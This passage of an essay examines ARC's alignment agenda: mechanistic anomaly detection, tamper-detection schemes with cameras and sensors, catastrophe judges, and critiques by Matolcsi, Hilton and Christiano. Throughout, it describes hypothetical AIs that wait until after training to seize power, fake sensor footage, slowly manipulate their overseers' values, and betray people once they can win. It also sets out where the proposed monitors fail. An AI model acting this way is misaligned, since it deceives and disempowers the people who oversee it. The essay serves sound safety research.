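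A clean set of days on which people thought well is much harder to put together. Whoever chose the days would need to know good thinking from bad, and even students who read dialogues for signs of manipulation agreed only moderately. If chatbots flatter most people on most days, flattery is part of the usual reason people are content, so a search for unusual reasons will never flag it. The method still avoids a written theory of value, as pointing to a strawberry plant does, but its standard of good judgment comes from whoever picks the examples.

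Xu gave an example of what the method could do with a clean set. An AI plans to seize power on day 50, but its training ends on day 40. Every day it checks the date, finds that it is too early, and behaves well. An explanation of its good behavior has to include that this check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the method can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the AI intends.

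The method might also flag a harmless AI that sees the year 2024 for the first time. False alarms are manageable if the world stays the same, because after a million training cases, only about one new case in a million should involve something absent from training. But people want AI to handle new situations. When Filan said he couldn't see how to exclude the bad behavior without excluding a lot of good behavior, Xu called this "the heart of the issue."

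### Good results for new reasons

A reader called Vaniver raised the same problem using the example of a cancer cure. Nobody has ever recovered because of a drug that doesn't exist yet, so there is no normal reason to compare the recovery with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but can be healthy for a new one. The method should examine how the camera came to show a healthy patient, while allowing doctors to invent new treatments.

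To do that, it has to identify where in the chain of causes to stop. ARC proposed finding that point by comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new invention stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. But if a robber fools both sensors, the nearest cause their readings share is the robber, further back in the chain than the diamond. The method could then accept the invention and reject the tampering. Christiano considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC mostly set it aside until it knew what explanations would look like.

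It is hard to say what the second sensor would be for a person's judgment. We would need several different signs that depend on clear thinking and little else. Tests of memory and arithmetic would miss a slow drift in values. The most obvious remaining sign is that people say they are thinking clearly, but people who had been subtly manipulated would still say so.

Another reader, Ramana Kumar, worried that the predictor's concept of "the same object" might match the human one in every training case but differ from it in a new one, so that the old explanation still applied even though the diamond was gone. Christiano answered that he didn't currently think this could happen, and asked what would be going on in the world to make the diamond appear undisturbed. Kumar also suspected that the approach was unfalsifiable because it seemed to define what a predictor knows as whatever its explanations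 distinguish. Christiano disagreed, arguing that researchers could test it, for example by planting hidden triggers in real models and checking whether the method distinguished the triggered behavior from ordinary behavior.

### Numbers that pass for primes

All of this assumes that one can tell different causes apart by examining the predictor. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a case where one can't, and the closest it finds is an old test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a.

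The number 561 also passes the test, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because the numbers one below its factors, 2, 10 and 16, all divide 560. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers, and they are so rare that random testing hardly ever finds one. But if someone asks a computer for a number that passes the test and also has a property that primes almost never have, the search may well return a Carmichael number.

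In ARC's analogy, passing the test is like sensors showing smiling faces. Primes are like people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers are like tampering. An AI that searches for plans with smiling faces could find tampering for the same reason that the computer found a Carmichael number. Mathematicians now have better tests that rule out Carmichael numbers, but they didn't have them until the 1970s. A powerful AI could similarly lack a way to tell happy people from tampered sensors. It could then disempower humanity without anything inside it registering the difference, so even an honest reporter could not reveal the tampering.

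ARC hoped there is always an efficient way to tell sufficiently distinct causes apart. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He wanted to avoid such a disaster whether or not anyone would say the AI "knew" what it was doing, because "knowledge" is too vague a word to rely on. That standard is stricter than ARC's in 2021, which counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knew better.

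This doubt has little to do with values. Even when everyone agrees on what a prime is, or on whether a person in front of a camera is alive, the AI could be unable to tell a real case from one that only looks real.

### A judge who can recognize a catastrophe

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he no longer believed in the plan. He explained why in three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025). By his account, most of the theoretical work in his last months there relied on the assumption that people already have a reliable judge of catastrophes that is too slow to consult about every action. The judge might be a weaker AI that people trust and that thinks for a very long time. ARC thought someone might build such a judge, but it mainly wanted to learn from the easier problem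 and then drop the assumption.

One use for the judge is to measure rare dangers, as Matolcsi describes in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). Suppose researchers can afford to test an AI on 10,000 inputs, and it does something catastrophic on one input in 100,000. The test has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. ARC would like to estimate the danger from the model's structure instead, and then train the model until the estimate is very low. Because the estimate measures how often the judge would object, it can be no better than the judge's standard for what counts as a catastrophe.

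In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi explains that the assumption was attractive because researchers with a judge of this kind "don't need to deal with any philosophical confusion in posing the question." Otherwise, they have to decide whether a strange new event is a dangerous anomaly or merely strange.

How much this assumes depends on the catastrophe. A judge needs no theory of value to object to an AI that overthrows a government. But ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a broader example, an AI assistant whose suggestion leads to "unnecessary large-scale harm." People who agree on all the facts about an epidemic can still disagree about whether a year of school closures was necessary.

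The delegation chain would require even more of the judge, which would have to recognize when decades of small influences had left people contented but worse at deciding what matters. If a slow AI could do that reliably, it could also tell people which changes of mind are improvements, which is much of what the chain is for. Anyone who assumes such a judge is therefore assuming an answer to the question ARC wanted to postpone.

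Matolcsi also wondered how anyone would know whether a trusted AI stays trustworthy while it thinks for a very long time and debates copies of itself. He remembered only a vague proposal for checking this. People face the same uncertainty about their own reflection, so replacing the human delegates with a slow machine would not remove it.

### Why the judge might not help

Matolcsi's main complaint was that ARC would hardly know how to use such a judge if it had one. He compared a strong chess program with a slow search through every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine finding parts of the program that correspond to parts of the search. Without such a match, researchers couldn't use the search to learn where to look inside the program for signs that it was about to play badly on purpose.

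Matolcsi was also skeptical of the phrase "for the usual reason." Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of microscopic robots, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but it isn't clear whether it stayed for the usual reason. His colleagues expected false alarms mainly in outlandish cases like this one, while he expected one whenever a robber brought a somewhat unfamiliar drill. He added that the disagreement might not be meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm to disagree about.

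The phrase "for the usual reason" can also cover too much. An AI that has always done whatever helps it gain power will behave well while people are watching and betray them when it can win. One could say that the betrayal happened for the usual reason, because the AI was seeking power all along.

ARC had another idea for telling harmless surprises from tampering, which was to delete half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI was honestly protecting the diamond, the thief may now get away, and then every camera shows an empty vault. If the AI was faking the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. Disagreement between the cameras would therefore be a sign of tampering, and nobody would have to define a good outcome.

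Matolcsi thought this was clever but found cases where it fails. If the robber is also attacking the cameras, deleting half of an honest AI's defenses leaves some cameras working and others showing fake footage, so the honest AI appears to have tampered with them. ARC had no solution to this case. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of that plan may produce no inconsistency.

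The idea seems to work even less well for manipulation. Carrying out only half of an attempt to talk someone out of their values leaves them somewhat less sure of those values, which is an ordinary state of mind.

### What Hilton and Christiano answered

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice president of research, replied that the best case for the work didn't depend on the plan Matolcsi was criticizing. He thought a formal theory of explanation would very likely be useful for something if ARC could develop one and convincingly apply it to neural networks. He agreed that the goal was daunting, and wanted ARC to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

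Matolcsi pressed Hilton on facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, with nothing more to explain. But a researcher could dismiss good behavior the same way, as something the model simply learned, and so miss deception. After talking to others, Hilton conceded that ARC couldn't avoid this problem in any realistic application.

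Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. ARC now expected to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen. It would accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer simple ones, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a certain model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the preference for simple facts should exclude it.

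Christiano admitted that some of this work remained but denied that postponing it was a shell game. He thought ARC was concentrating on the hard part of the problem, which he took to be finding explanations. He and Hilton were both answering objections about explanations, and neither addressed what should count as a catastrophe.

### Where ARC put its effort

ARC's own accounts of its work since 2022 support the charge of neglect. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists seven open subproblems, such as how to measure the quality of an explanation and whether every behavior has one. None is about what makes an outcome good. The closest is about where to spend effort, and ARC's answer is to concentrate on behavior that could be catastrophic. One reader wanted some mention of what counts as correct AI behavior in new situations and how the AI would learn what people want there. In *Competing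 with sampling* (2025), researchers still estimate the combined output of a neural network and a catastrophe detector. Other recent posts on ARC's blog cover better ways to estimate what networks do, including a public contest to improve ARC's algorithms.

Winer is more direct about what is missing. His 2026 plan requires methods for estimating a model's behavior, tools for finding structure in it during training, and a way to handle real-world data. It also requires "something to align to," which he describes as a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. This function must exist, even if it is slow and impractical.

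He favors a local kind of deference to the user's future self, close to ARC's 2021 proposal, over a list of moral rules. It too needs decoupled evaluation, which he calls decoupled feedback. He considers this "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside," and the sort that ARC's tools would have to handle. He suspects that if the tools work at all, they could train a model to defer in this way, but he says ARC hasn't done the work to find out how.

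Winer includes mechanistic anomaly detection in his plan as an optional extra. He writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set it aside while studying why models perform well in training.

That matters more because the method may not be optional for every purpose. In his footnotes, Winer says it might help distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody hacked the cameras, and so might help with finding something to align to. The part of the agenda he calls the most neglected may therefore depend on the part nobody there can yet describe.

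### A one-in-ten bet

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains why the effort went elsewhere. He describes ARC's work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he considers 20–30% likely. The work depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that people can find these explanations without much more effort than it took to train the network. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

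Both bets are about explanations, and both could fail even if someone gave ARC a perfect definition of a good future. The 20% estimate about distinct causes and most of Matolcsi's objections would also still apply if ARC had that definition. These are serious reasons to doubt that ARC will get honest answers out of a powerful model, so they weaken the first half of the reduction. They are not evidence that the second half hides the difficulty of specifying values.

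In a footnote to his post, Christiano writes that explanations should eventually help ARC define goals in terms of the causes of what people observe. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all, and a method for using them will be worth little if they can't be found.

The drawback of postponing these answers is that they may come too late. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If existing methods break down, he expects people will probably have months or years, not decades, to find another approach. So if ARC's bet succeeds, somebody will need the answers soon, but Winer doesn't expect ARC to be able to test any for years.

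In the comments, Christiano described how far ARC might get before then. Its tools would never report that a model is trying to take over. But people could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, which should jump when a takeover attempt begins. This requires no definition of a takeover because it relies on what investigators would find. An AI could still take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. People could ask instead about a huge investigation, carried out with all the AI shut down at the most damning moment. Christiano thought answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants.

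He called even this "far from bulletproof." He wrote that ARC would at some point have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of patterns in people's observations, not only to the observations. One reason to agree with him is that the AI may have changed the investigators' values too.

### What "acceptable" has to carry

One commenter doubted that explanations could ever provide what ARC needs. On this view, alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result, so no study of the model alone can establish it. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. Even with a complete explanation, researchers must decide which differences inside the model matter, using words such as "acceptable," "equivalent"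 and "relevant." The commenter objected that these words are "carrying the entire problem," because someone has to say to whom the outcome must be acceptable, over what period, and whether it counts if that person has false beliefs.

The commenter compared this to judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted, which requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, how other people would be affected, and whether the employee could have asked. "What the manager wanted" may not refer to any single thing. The commenter did think explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system opened data it had no right to see or did something irreversible without asking. But these are the matters that people can specify in advance.

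The closest thing to a reply is Christiano's answer to another commenter, who had asked what would preserve a goal's intended meaning as it enters the training process. He said that ARC was working for now on computations, where the meaning is exact, and would later move on to things that people can observe and still define fairly easily. The complicated part, he said, is pointing to something that nobody has a good definition for. For example, ARC would like to say that the presence of a diamond is whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He had some thoughts about why this should work, but said it was "far from a complete story."

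The commenter is right that a model's weights don't settle what is acceptable. Under ARC's 2021 proposal, people decide that. In the employee example, the manager would learn what happened and then judge it. This deals with mistaken requests and changed circumstances without a theory of what the manager wanted. It also answers "acceptable to whom?" for a single user, though other people affected by the decision may want a say.

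It doesn't help if the employee has spent the intervening months trying to sway the manager's opinions. ARC would then need to point to the manager's good judgment the way Christiano hopes to point to the diamond, as the usual cause of something people can observe. A camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. When managers approve of what an employee did, the usual cause may be good judgment, but it may also be habit or liking for the employee.
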